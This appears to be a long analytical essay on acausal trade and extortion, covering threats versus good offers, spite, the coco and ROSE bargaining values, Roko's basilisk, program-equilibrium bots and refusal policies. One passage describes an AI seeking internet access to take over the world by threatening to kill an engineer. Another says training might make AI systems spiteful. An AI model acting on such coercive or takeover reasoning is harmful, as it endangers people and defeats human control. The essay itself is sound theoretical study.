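An indifferent agent can make any trade that benefits it, such as paying Bob $600 for a favour. It can also offer to stop harm that it causes as a side effect. Suppose a distant civilisation's industries cause suffering, and switching to cleaner methods would make that civilisation 10 units worse off and civilisation A 200 units better off. Without a trade, the distant civilisation has no reason to switch. If it offers to switch in return for help, and giving that help makes A 20 units worse off, A still gains 180 units overall. The offer is therefore good, provided the distant civilisation didn't choose the dirty methods in order to get something for giving them up.

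A rival can offer mutual restraint. Suppose two civilisations have 100 units of resources each. One wants as much wilderness in the universe as possible, and the other wants as little as possible. Each unit spent on wilderness creates or clears one unit of it, which helps one side by 1 and sets the other back by 1. A unit spent on an aim that the other side doesn't mind gains the spender only 0.8. Each civilisation therefore spends everything on wilderness, so their efforts cancel out and both get 0. If both spent everything on those other aims instead, each would get 80.

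If only one civilisation holds back, it gets 80 from its other aim but loses 100 to its rival, for a total of −20, while the rival gets 100. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, but an easier one than the exchange of help in the previous section. A civilisation loses 20 by holding back and gains 100 if the other holds back. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if it makes the other more than 20 percentage points more likely to do the same. The threshold was 33 points when each side gave up 100 to provide 300.

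A civilisation also needs less knowledge to offer restraint than to offer help, because it only has to know which of its own projects the other hates. The earlier argument that harm needs less precision than help therefore doesn't count against offers of restraint.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. The contest over wilderness is costly in this sense because the two sides, although they never meet, waste resources undoing each other's work.

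### Spiteful agents

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Some spiteful agents would want to harm everyone, and others only a particular group or those they believe have wronged them. Vengefulness is very common among humans, but a wish to seriously harm others unconditionally is rare.

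According to Macé and colleagues, spite makes conflict more attractive in two ways. A spiteful agent is less bothered by the destruction of its own resources if the other side loses too, and it values winning more because the other side ends up with less.

We can add spite to the example of Alice's button, which costs her $500 to press and destroys all $10,000 of Bob's money. Suppose she values each dollar Bob loses as much as *s* dollars of her own. Pressing the button is then worth 10,000*s* − 500 dollars to her, so she would press it for its own sake if *s* were above 0.05. She might still prefer that Bob pay her not to press it. A payment of *x* dollars is worth *x* + *sx* to her, since she also values his loss, so the least she would accept is (10,000*s* − 500)/(1 + *s*).

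Spite affects ordinary trade as well. Suppose Alice has no button and wants the favour that is worth $1,000 to her and costs Bob $500. Any profit Bob makes counts against the deal for her, so the most she would pay is (1,000 + 500*s*)/(1 + *s*).

| *s* | Would Alice press the button by default? | Least she would accept not to press it | Most she would pay for the favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | $0 | $1,000 |
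| 0.5 | Yes | $3,000 | $833 |
| 1 | Yes | $4,750 | $750 |
| 4 | Yes | $7,900 | $600 |
| 20 | Yes | $9,500 | $524 |

Bob would pay up to $10,000 to keep the rest of his money, and he would do the favour for anything above $500. Some price suits them both, however large *s* is. Spite reduces what Bob can get from a deal, but it rules out deals only if Alice cares about nothing except his loss, because anything that helped one would then hurt the other.

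Suppose Alice demands $5,000 not to press the button. This is a good offer if *s* is 1, because Bob would otherwise lose everything, but a bad offer if *s* is 0, because she would otherwise leave him alone. An indifferent agent can therefore gain by seeming or becoming spiteful.

Spite may also arise without anyone choosing it. Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour spite in AI systems because it works as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses in a conflict, they are more likely to comply with its demands. Judged against the default point, such an agent's demands count as good offers, because it would do the harm anyway and never adopted its spite to gain influence. Yet it is spiteful only because spite gave agents like it influence. The same problem arose with the surviving photographers who happened to work where affairs were common.

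### Bargaining with threats that each side chooses

If Alice would take anything above $4,750 and Bob would pay anything up to $10,000, they still have to settle on a price. The Nash bargaining solution is one way to choose it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory to situations where threats can play a role.

In bargaining with variable threats, each side commits itself to whichever threat will get it the best settlement, as at the threat point in Treutlein's model. With side payments in money, we can work out what the best threat is. Let *M* be the largest total the two sides can reach together, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. They split the gain from agreeing equally, so the first side gets

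*d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

The threats don't affect *M*, so the first side wants to make *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible and the second wants to make it as small as possible. A side benefits from threatening an action that would lose it $1 if the same action would lose the other side $2.

### The coco value

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) show that the major theories of bargaining with variable threats all give the same answer for two players who know the game and can make side payments. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, and give a formula for it.

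If an outcome gives the first player *A* and the second player *B*, we can split these payoffs into a shared part and an opposed part. The shared part gives each player (*A* + *B*)/2. The opposed part gives the first player (*A* − *B*)/2 and the second player (*B* − *A*)/2. If the opposed parts are treated as the payoffs of a separate game, one player's gain in that game is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the highest shared part that any outcome offers plus the amount that player can guarantee itself in the separate game.

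The working paper of the same title, by Kalai and Kalai (2011), illustrates this with two hot-dog sellers. The first earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. The beach has 100 customers and the airport has 40, and the sellers split the customers if they go to the same place. They earn the most in total if the first goes to the airport and earns $40 while the second goes to the beach and earns $200. An equal split of that $240 gives each $120. If each instead tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible, both go to the beach, where the first earns $50 less than the second. The coco value moves half of that difference, $25, from the first seller's share to the second's. The first therefore gets $95 and the second gets $145, which means the second pays the first $55 to stay at the airport.

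For Alice's button, we measure payoffs as changes from the default, so both parts are zero if she doesn't press it. If she does, the shared part is (−500 − 10,000)/2 = −5,250 and the opposed part is (−500 + 10,000)/2 = 4,750. The best shared part is 0, and the most she can guarantee in the opposed game is 4,750, so Bob pays her $4,750 even though nobody has produced anything.

If Bob has his counterthreat, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, both press their buttons in the opposed game. Alice then loses $2,500 and Bob loses $11,000, so the opposed part is half the difference, or $4,250.

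In a pure trade, by contrast, both agents gain equally. Suppose Alice can give Bob something that is worth 300 to him and costs her 100. Giving it adds 200 to the total, so the shared part is 100 for each of them. In the opposed game, Alice gives nothing because giving would leave her worse off relative to Bob, so the opposed part is 0. Bob therefore pays her 200 for it, and each gains 100.

| What Alice and Bob can do | Shared part | Opposed part | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
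|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has her button | 0 | 4,750 | +4,750 | −4,750 |
| Bob also has his counterthreat | 0 | 4,250 | +4,250 | −4,250 |
| Alice can make the trade | 100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| Alice has her button and can make the trade | 100 | 4,750 | +4,850 | −4,650 |

The last row matters most for the choice between threats and good offers. Alice can both trade and threaten, so the chance to trade doesn't make her give up her threat.

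### Why the ability to harm becomes profitable

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* explains that each side in the opposed game tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's, as a spiteful agent with an *s* of 1 would. This is why the $4,750 that Bob pays an indifferent Alice under the coco value also appears in the table of spiteful preferences, as the least that a spiteful Alice with an *s* of 1 would accept.

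Alice gains 50 cents for each extra dollar of damage she can do to Bob, and loses 50 cents for each extra dollar that doing the damage would cost her. A threat is therefore worthless if carrying it out would cost the sender at least as much as the receiver, which Kalai and Kalai regard as a merit of the coco value. Alice's earlier 10% threat, with a button that cost them both the same, worked only because Bob had to accept or refuse her demand as it stood, whereas here neither side can dictate terms.

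Rewarding the ability to do harm also gives agents a reason to invest in that ability. Suppose that neither Alice nor Bob has a button, but each can build one like hers for $1,000. If only Alice builds one, she gains $3,750 and Bob loses $4,750. If both do, the opposed part is zero, no money changes hands, and each has wasted $1,000. Each does better by building a button, whatever the other does. An agreement not to build any would save each of them $1,000, but it would only return them to the default, since neither would want a button except to influence the other.

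Kalai and Kalai defend the coco value by deriving it from axioms, one of which is that a player can never gain by losing an option. They illustrate this axiom with two neighbours who share a lawn. Whoever waters it gains 1, and the other gains 5. The coco value is 3 each, so the neighbour who doesn't water pays the other 2. If one neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the other would still water the lawn to gain 1, so the neighbour with the broken sprinkler could keep the full 5 and pay nothing. Each neighbour would then have a reason to break their own sprinkler. The axiom rules out gaining this way, and the coco value remains 3 each.

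Judged against the default point, the working neighbour's demand for 2 is a bad offer, like the housemate's threat to stop cleaning, because she would have watered the lawn without being paid. Kalai and Kalai accept that the payment may seem unfair if she owns the lawn and he only enjoys looking at it. Together with the other axioms, this harmless-sounding axiom leaves the coco value as the only solution, and so it rewards Alice for having her button.

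A distant receiver's payment may be worth less to the sender than it costs the receiver. If each dollar Bob gives up is worth only 60 cents to Alice, the Nash solution starting from her threat has him give up about $4,583, which is worth $2,750 to her. The threat is less profitable for her, but Bob loses almost as much as before.

Another difficulty is that Kalai and Kalai wrote mainly for an arbitrator who wants a fair and efficient outcome. They note that countries may find no arbitrator who can enforce their commitments. Distant agents certainly have none, so they would have to settle on the same division independently, and each would have to believe that the other would carry out its threat.

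### The ROSE value

Starting the bargaining from what each side would do for its own sake is one way to try to remove the reward for threats, but a tiny change in preferences can then greatly change the outcome. Suppose Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000, and pressing it costs her $10. She wouldn't press it by default, so Bob pays nothing. If pressing it were instead worth $10 to her, she would press it by default, and Bob would pay her $5,005 if they split the gain from stopping her evenly.

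The ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction, is an alternative that avoids this jump. For two players with transferable payoffs, it works like this:

- A coin toss decides which player moves first, and that player commits to a strategy.
- The other player would respond by maximising its own payoff. The first mover pays it just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead, and takes what is left.
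- The second player then proposes the best outcome for the two of them overall. It guarantees the first mover the amount that the first mover could have extracted and keeps the rest.
- Each player's value is its average over the two possible orders.

If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the most that players 1 and 2 could each extract by moving first, player 1 gets (*M* + *e*₁ − *e*₂)/2. The coco value has the same form, but with the payoffs from carrying out the threats in place of *e*₁ and *e*₂.

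Alice's button doesn't help her here. Pressing it lowers the total by $10,500 and the most Bob could get for himself by $10,000, so she would lose the $500 difference. She does better to leave it alone, and Bob pays her nothing. If pressing it were worth $10 to her, Bob would pay her $10 not to.

The ROSE value is guaranteed to stay the same if each player gets buttons that destroy the others' payoffs at no cost to the presser, however powerful the buttons are. Players also reach the largest possible total, and no player gets less than it could have guaranteed itself alone. When one side can only pay, the ROSE value is provably the only solution that meets a short list of such conditions, but the general case is less settled. When payoffs aren't transferable, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players have to choose among them.

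| What Alice and Bob can do | Bob's change, coco value | Bob's change, ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has her button | −4,750 | 0 |
| Bob also has his counterthreat | −4,250 | 0 |
| Alice can make the trade | +100 | +200 |
| Alice can commit to pressing her button unless Bob pays | −4,750 | about −5,000 |

In the trade, Bob gets the whole gain and Alice gets back only the 100 her gift costs. This is a weakness if we want agents to have a reason to make good offers. For example, a baker who has already made a loaf would get almost nothing for it. The problem disappears if the gift and the payment form a single exchange that both must agree to. Each could then take the whole gain by moving first, so they split it evenly. The problem also disappears if the exchange is symmetric. If each side can give up 100 to provide the other with 300, each gains 200 under both the ROSE value and the coco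 value.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for acausal extortion. The guarantee covers buttons that do the same damage whatever the other side does, but a threat does harm only if the receiver doesn't comply. Suppose Alice can commit to pressing the button unless Bob hands over nearly all his money. If she moves first, he does best to pay, so she extracts almost $10,000. She gets nothing if he moves first, because he commits to paying nothing. Averaged over the two orders, he loses about $5,000, slightly more than under the coco value.

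Even so, the ROSE value removes the incentive to threaten ever greater harm. Under the ROSE value, if Alice wants only the $500 favour from Bob, a conditional threat leaves him $250 worse off than the default, whether her button would destroy $1,000 or all $10,000 of his money. Under the coco value, he loses $4,500 more if she has the more powerful button.

The ROSE value also assumes that both players know all the payoffs and are willing to bargain this way. An indifferent agent with a powerful button would prefer the coco value and has no reason to accept less unless receivers refuse to give more.

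### When the best offer is still a good one

Suppose that a hostile agent would do no harm by default, that it can commit to any threat, and that the two sides settle on the coco value. Compared with the default, the receiver's gain or loss is then half of

(total gain from trade) − (harm the sender could do − what the harm would cost the sender).

The sender therefore does better with a good offer than with a threat only if the trade is worth more in total than the threat's net damage. Alice's gift adds $200 in total, far less than the $9,500 net damage from her button.

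This gives a simple test for distant agents, which can often use the same effort to help or to harm. Suppose that with 100 units of effort, a sender can either relieve 300 units of suffering or cause 300. The trade adds 200 to the total and the threat does net damage of 200, so the receiver ends up at its default. The offer is bad if harm takes any less effort than help and good if it takes more, though the threat still reduces the receiver's gain.

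The test changes if the receiver has the same powers over the sender. Their threats then cancel out, and each gains 200 from exchanging help. Two equally hostile and equally dangerous agents can therefore make each other good offers, while a much weaker agent may get only bad offers, even from a sender that is indifferent to it.

An agent that would do harm by default can make a good offer by agreeing not to. A rival might give up a contested aim, or a spiteful agent might refrain from harming others. The offer is good if the receiver would rather give what the agent asks in return than suffer the harm. Such agents may be the worst to share a universe with, but their offers are more often good by this measure because the default is so bad.

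Bob may not be able to tell whether Alice is spiteful or indifferent. Suppose she would demand $4,800 in either case. If he pays, he loses $4,800. If his policy is to refuse, a spiteful Alice destroys his $10,000. An indifferent Alice leaves him alone if she foresees his refusal, since she gains nothing by pressing the button. He does better to refuse unless he thinks there is at least a 48% chance that she is spiteful.

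## Whether a threat can be believed without contact

If Bob knows that Alice is spiteful, he has good reason to believe her threat, because she would press the button for its own sake. If she is indifferent, he has reason to doubt it, because pressing the button after he refuses would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. In person, she could convince him by doing part of the damage first, but without contact she can't show him anything. The best-known example of an acausal threat has the same problem.

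### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that wants to do good and so wants to exist as early as possible. He suggested that it might commit to punishing people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw this would have a reason to donate. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they would be better able to model it. He meant the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

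The basilisk is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts a person at risk. Unlike a threat between universes, this threat has a causal link in one direction. A donation can help bring the AI into existence, but a later punishment can't affect the donation. Donors would have to predict the AI's behaviour, while the AI might be able to look up who donated instead of predicting it.

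Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the subject there for several years. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia article about the affair, he wanted to stop the spread of potentially harmful ideas, but the ban drew attention to Roko's argument. The site's users had generally rejected the argument, but many outsiders took the ban as a sign that they accepted it. Yudkowsky later called his reaction foolish. He said he had never thought Roko's version was right but had worried that some variant might be.

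### Yudkowsky's reply

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained why he thought the threat would not work. His main argument has three premises:

- Once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change what they did.
- If the AI can influence people through their expectations, it would rather have them expect punishment and then save itself the expense.
- The AI gains from really punishing people only if they know it well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff, and nobody does.

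If all three premises are true, the AI has no incentive to punish anyone. But the first depends on causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that most arguments for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma also count against it. An updateless sender judges its policy as a whole, and Alice's policy of pressing the button after a refusal is worth having if Bob is likely enough to pay. The argument therefore depends mainly on the other two.

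A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why the AI couldn't reason that punishment slightly raises the chance that people will cooperate. Whether a slight increase is enough depends on how often threats fail. If Bob pays half the time when Alice means her threat, failures cost her an average of $250, so a sincere threat must make him at least 25 percentage points more likely to pay than a bluff would. If he pays nine times in ten, failures cost her an average of only $50, and an increase of five points is enough.

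The size of the increase depends on how well Bob can tell whether she means the threat. Suppose he judges this correctly with probability *c*, and pays only if he thinks she means it. A real threat is then worth $1,000*c* − $500(1 − *c*) to her, and a bluff is worth $1,000(1 − *c*).

| Chance that Bob judges Alice correctly | Value of a real threat | Value of a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $250 | $500 |
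| 0.6 | $400 | $400 |
| 0.8 | $700 | $200 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 |

If *c* is below 0.6, Alice does better to bluff. Bob can work this out too, so he has no reason to pay. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it also suggests that a receiver might not need very detailed knowledge of the sender. If Alice threatens only a 10% chance of pressing the button, a refusal costs her $50 on average when she follows through, and *c* only has to exceed 0.51.

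*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* leaves open how credibility depends on the payoffs. In this model, the payoffs affect credibility only through *r*₁, the sender's possible gain divided by its possible loss. For the threat to be credible, Bob's accuracy must be above (*r*₁ + 1)/(2*r*₁ + 1), which is close to one half when *r*₁ is large and close to one when it is small.

Someone who is only guessing about senders in general cannot reach even 51% accuracy. The test is whether Bob would have judged differently if Alice's policy had been different. A person who vaguely imagines a future AI will imagine the same thing whatever that AI would really do, so the AI gains nothing by carrying out its threat. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly argues that a specific deal with an AI would require modelling it in great detail, which no human can do.

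### Whether promises have the same problem

Once Bob has done the favour, Alice gains nothing by paying him $600, so she has a reason to break her promise. If he does the favour only when he predicts that she will pay, and he predicts correctly with probability *c*, she gains an average of $400*c* by keeping her promise and $1,000(1 − *c*) by breaking it. Keeping it is better for her only if *c* is above about 0.71.

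Bob also has to be much more confident in a promise than in a threat before he acts on it. The favour costs him $500, so he should do it only if he thinks she is more than 83% likely to pay. But he should give in to the threat if he thinks she is more than 10% likely to press the button.

| Alice's offer | Accuracy needed to make her honest | Confidence Bob needs before complying |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 60% | 10% |
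| Threat, if Bob retaliates | 78% | 9% |
| Promise of $600 | 71% | 83% |

In this example, the problem is worse for the promise than for the original threat, because Alice gives up $600 every time the promise works. The problem is smaller for promises that require giving up little. In the earlier trade between civilisations, each gave up 1 unit to provide the other with 100, so keeping the bargain is worthwhile if the other side's accuracy is even slightly above 50%.

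The obstacles Yudkowsky describes therefore don't by themselves favour good offers over threats. *Roko's basilisk* also points out that an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can commit to carrying out a threat, even at a loss to itself. If lack of contact makes threats harder to believe than promises, there must be another reason.

### Who wants to be understood

One possible reason is that Bob's accuracy depends partly on Bob, who has an interest in understanding good offers but not threats. He wants his accuracy to stay below the 60% that would give Alice a reason to mean her threat. Yudkowsky thought that two AI systems with a strong interest in cooperating might manage to learn enough about each other. But he asked why anyone would make that effort to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. He had made the same point in 2010, writing that a distant blackmailer has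 a motive to follow through only if its target thinks about it in enough detail.

This gives good offers an advantage, but Bob may come across threats while he looks for them. Suppose he studies distant agents to find trades, and gains 100 from each trade but loses 1,000 to each credible threat he discovers. He gains from the search only if he finds more than ten trades for every threat. He might instead study senders in full and ignore whatever makes their threats credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might choose to ignore such evidence.

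Alice could try to make ignorance useless by pressing the button on all receivers who don't pay, including those who never thought about her. Courts similarly refuse to accept ignorance of the law as an excuse. But this works only on receivers who know enough to expect such a policy, and Alice loses $500 on each one who doesn't. If two-thirds or more of all receivers never think about her, she can't make a profit even if all the others pay.

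### Senders that can predict the receiver without help

Bob may not be able to stop Alice from studying him, even if he refuses to study her. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another. It suggests that accurate prediction could make trust and cooperation easier.

Simulation could also make extortion easier for agents in contact. Suppose only one in ten people like Bob would pay. If Alice threatened them all, she would lose an average of $350 per person. If she simulates each person first and threatens only those who would pay, she gains an average of $100 per person simulated, minus the cost of the simulation.

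A distant sender can't save money in this way, because its threat is a policy of punishing the refusals it predicts. If Alice spared everyone who would refuse, she would have no threat, so she has to punish them and still loses $350 on average. She can use prediction to choose which kinds of receiver to threaten, as long as a receiver can't escape the threat just by being disposed to refuse.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that one-sided prediction helps the side that predicts less well. If Alice can simulate Bob but he can't simulate her, his commitment to refuse can influence her, but her commitment to press the button can't influence him because he can't see it. Bob has this advantage only if he has made the commitment, which raises the problem of who commits first, discussed in the next section.

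The essay also describes an AI that needs internet access to take over the world. It demands that an engineer connect it, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over by another route. The AI can probably predict the engineer much better than he can predict it. But it would have no reason to kill him after it had won, so it is unclear whether it could make the threat credible. The essay's author still suspects that a superintelligence could get most people to give in if they had not prepared.

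### Mutual knowledge through simulation

Two agents fall into an infinite regress if each tries to learn what the other would do in the obvious way, by simulating the other. Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, who is simulating Bob, and so on.

Oesterheld solved this problem for computer programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. His program has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two such programs play each other, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and each program above it copies that choice.

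*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a version in which both agents watch the same simulation of their encounter. The simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on. Each attempt to start another simulation has, say, a 1% chance of failing, so the chain eventually ends. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

A single simulation would not produce cooperation. Agents that saw one would know that they were real and that nobody would copy their choices, so they would defect. With nested simulations, an agent can't tell whether it is real. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a simulated agent defect, and defect after that. With Hofstadter's payoffs, an agent that has seen only cooperation gets 3 by cooperating. It has a 1% chance of being real, in which case defecting gets it 5. Otherwise, if it defects, the agents watching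 it will defect too and the real agent will get 1, so defecting is worth only about 1.04 on average.

Kovarik and colleagues note that the same strategy can also support unequal deals. One agent could insist that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. The disadvantaged agent's average payoff would be about 2.7 and the other's about 3.2. Accepting is still better for the disadvantaged agent than refusing, which would give it about 1.

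Kovarik and colleagues call this extortion. But if both agents would defect by default, the disadvantaged agent still gains 1.7 from the deal, so by the definition used here it is an unfair but good offer. Bad offers are possible too. The researchers prove that their game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. In such games, if players care enough about later rounds, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to. If the game includes Alice's button, she can limit Bob to nothing, so regular payments from Bob to Alice can be an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, he never pays and she never presses the button.

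### Mutual knowledge through proof

Agents can also try to prove what the other will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two trivially different versions would defect against each other. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as its methods of proof are reliable, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

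When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. One might expect them to get stuck, but Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate. The theorem applies to formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will cooperate, and the reverse is also true.
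2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will cooperate.
3. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that both cooperate.
4. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

This also works if the programs are in different languages, or if they check only proofs up to some large enough length. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though it could gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

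In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that distant civilisations would use proofs about each other rather than simulations, because proofs take much less computing power and avoid the endless regress of simulating each other. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview about programs that read each other's code, Oesterheld discusses whether the two methods are compatible. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that Oesterheld's simulating program will cooperate, and the simulating program copies FairBot. By Löb's theorem, this is enough for both to cooperate.

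### Why visible code does not settle who wins

The argument from Löb's theorem doesn't require the agreement to be good for both sides. Suppose Alice spares Bob if she can prove that he will pay, and presses the button otherwise. Bob pays if he can prove that she will spare him. Each one's action depends on a proof about the other's, as with two FairBots, so he pays and she spares him.

Bob's rule is too generous, because he would also pay an Alice who could be proved harmless. He can correct this the way PrudentBot improves on FairBot, by also requiring a proof that she would press the button on someone who always refuses. He then still pays an Alice who threatens him, but not a harmless one.

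If Bob refuses whatever Alice does, she finds no proof that he will pay, so she presses the button and both lose. She would have done better with a program that never pressed it against someone who always refuses. But if she had such a program, a more prudent Bob would not pay her either, so each side's best program depends on the other's.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution to extortion even when both agents can see each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The receiver might refuse, and the sender might foresee this and make no threat, but it is just as plausible that the sender visibly commits to carrying out the threat and the receiver gives in. The essay leaves open whether better prediction on both sides helps senders or receivers. Barasz and colleagues also ran into several obstacles when they tried to define a best program for the Prisoner's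 Dilemma, where the two sides at least share an interest in cooperating.

Visible code removes Yudkowsky's obstacles. If *c* is 1, nobody can bluff, so threats and promises both become credible. Alice would then get $1,000 from a threat that Bob obeys and $400 from a promise that he accepts.

### Advanced AI systems

Yudkowsky's reply may not protect minds that know more than people do, because its third premise is about what people know. Wei Dai raises this worry about advanced AI, whether or not its aims match people's, in the comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* mentioned earlier. He thinks fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.

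*Worrying less about acausal extortion* offers the more optimistic guess that a mind capable of simulating an extorter would probably also know how to find trading partners that won't extort it. That may be true, but this knowledge would not stop hostile agents from making threats.

Wei Dai's concern is more serious if advanced minds can become transparent to one another. Some people expect this to be easy, because designers could build minds that can prove what they believe and intend. They add that one can trust a system in some respects without knowing all its details. For example, someone who knows how the game-playing program AlphaZero was trained can be confident that it won't deliberately lose a match for a bribe, without examining the finished program.

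Others reply that nobody has yet built a robust, powerful agent whose aims are fully known. They also doubt that two agents of similar ability could fully understand each other. A much more capable agent might understand a weaker one, but the weaker one could not check the stronger one's promises or threats. The weaker agent would then be in the position of Bob, who can't understand a sender that can simulate him.

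Agents without contact can't send each other their code, so even perfectly transparent minds would have nothing to examine. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* accepts that superintelligences could model each other with good enough descriptions, but argues that no such descriptions exist. Distant agents would therefore have to reason about broad types of mind, as in the reply to the many-gods objection, and trust or fear a whole class of senders rather than a particular one.

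If Bob judges Alice only by her class, he will react the same way whether or not she means her threat or promise. She therefore does better to bluff, unless her choice is correlated with those of the other senders in her class.

Copies are the main exception, since an agent can learn about its copies by examining itself. According to the essay, AI systems may have many copies or close variants, which would make their trading partners much easier to model. But copies that care about the same things wherever those things happen have little reason to threaten one another. Extortion would be more likely between agents that reason the same way but have different aims, because they could predict each other and still have something to gain from threats.

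## Refusing threats as a policy, and who commits first

An agent that predicts others well can see who would pay, and it can also see who wouldn't. Bob might therefore protect himself with a refusal policy, which is a settled disposition not to comply with threats, whatever they threaten. The argument for having one goes like this:

1. Bob would refuse any threat, even if refusing cost him far more than paying.
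2. Alice predicts this.
3. Alice threatens only when she expects to gain from it.
4. Threatening Bob would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so she leaves him alone.

If the policy works, Bob never suffers the harm he is prepared to suffer. But the third step requires Alice to respond to her prediction. A sender that would make its threat regardless of its prediction could foresee Bob's refusal perfectly and still destroy his $10,000. Someone who justifies a threat by saying it might work does respond to predictions, because a firm enough refusal removes that justification. The argument fails only against a sender that would carry out its threat even when certain that doing so would achieve nothing.

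Without contact, the argument also depends on whether Alice chooses a policy for Bob alone. If she does, his refusal gives her reason to drop the threat. But if she chooses one policy for everybody of Bob's general type, and 40% of them would pay, the threat earns her $100 per person on average. She then keeps the threat and punishes Bob for refusing. His refusal protects him only if enough of the others refuse too.

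### Senders that threaten regardless

Suppose Bob thinks a sender has probability *r* of being stubborn, meaning it will threaten him whether or not he would pay. All other senders threaten only if he would pay. If he always pays, he loses $1,000 to each sender. If he always refuses, only the stubborn ones threaten him, and he loses an average of $10,000*r* per sender. Refusing is better if *r* is below 10%, which in the earlier example means that fewer than nine of the 90 possible threateners are stubborn.

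This threshold rises with the demand, from 50% at $5,000 to 90% at $9,000. A sender that knew Bob would always pay would ask for nearly everything he has, so always paying is worse than refusing unless almost all senders are stubborn.

Bob could also refuse just often enough to make threats unprofitable. Since pressing the button costs Alice $500, a demand of *D* dollars is unprofitable if Bob pays with a probability below 500/(*D* + 500). *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) calls a similar, common proposal the Fair Policy. A player who follows it makes a fair demand and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are.

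| Demand | Bob must pay less often than | Bob's expected loss if a stubborn sender threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 83% | $1,750 |
| $1,000 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 9% | $9,545 |

If Bob always refused, he would lose the full $10,000 each time, so paying occasionally reduces his losses to stubborn senders without attracting others. But he has to know what pressing the button costs Alice. If it really costs her $400, a demand of $1,000 is profitable once he pays more than 29% of the time. Paying just under a third of the time would then attract the threats he meant to deter, and he would refuse most of them.

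### What decision theories advise once a threat exists

Suppose Alice is in contact with Bob and he has received her threat. If Bob follows causal decision theory and believes her, he pays, because paying prevents a loss of $10,000. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that a purely causal agent may be a poor extorter, since it might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat when doing so no longer benefits it.

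Under evidential decision theory, the receiver should usually make the same choice. Before the message came, a disposition to refuse would have been evidence that no threat was coming. Once Bob knows he has been threatened, refusing can't be evidence against it. He then has reason to refuse only if refusing is evidence about something else, such as how often others will threaten him later.

Under functional decision theory, Bob treats Alice's prediction and his own choice as depending on the same decision procedure, so if he refuses, she probably predicted this and didn't threaten him. Suppose she threatens Bob only if she expects him to pay, predicts correctly with probability *c*, and always carries out the threat if he refuses. A policy of paying then costs Bob $1,000*c* on average, and a policy of refusing costs him $10,000(1 − *c*).

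| Alice's accuracy | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

A functional agent therefore refuses if Alice's accuracy is above about 91% and pays if it is lower. Causal and evidential agents pay at every accuracy in the table, and Alice can predict that too.

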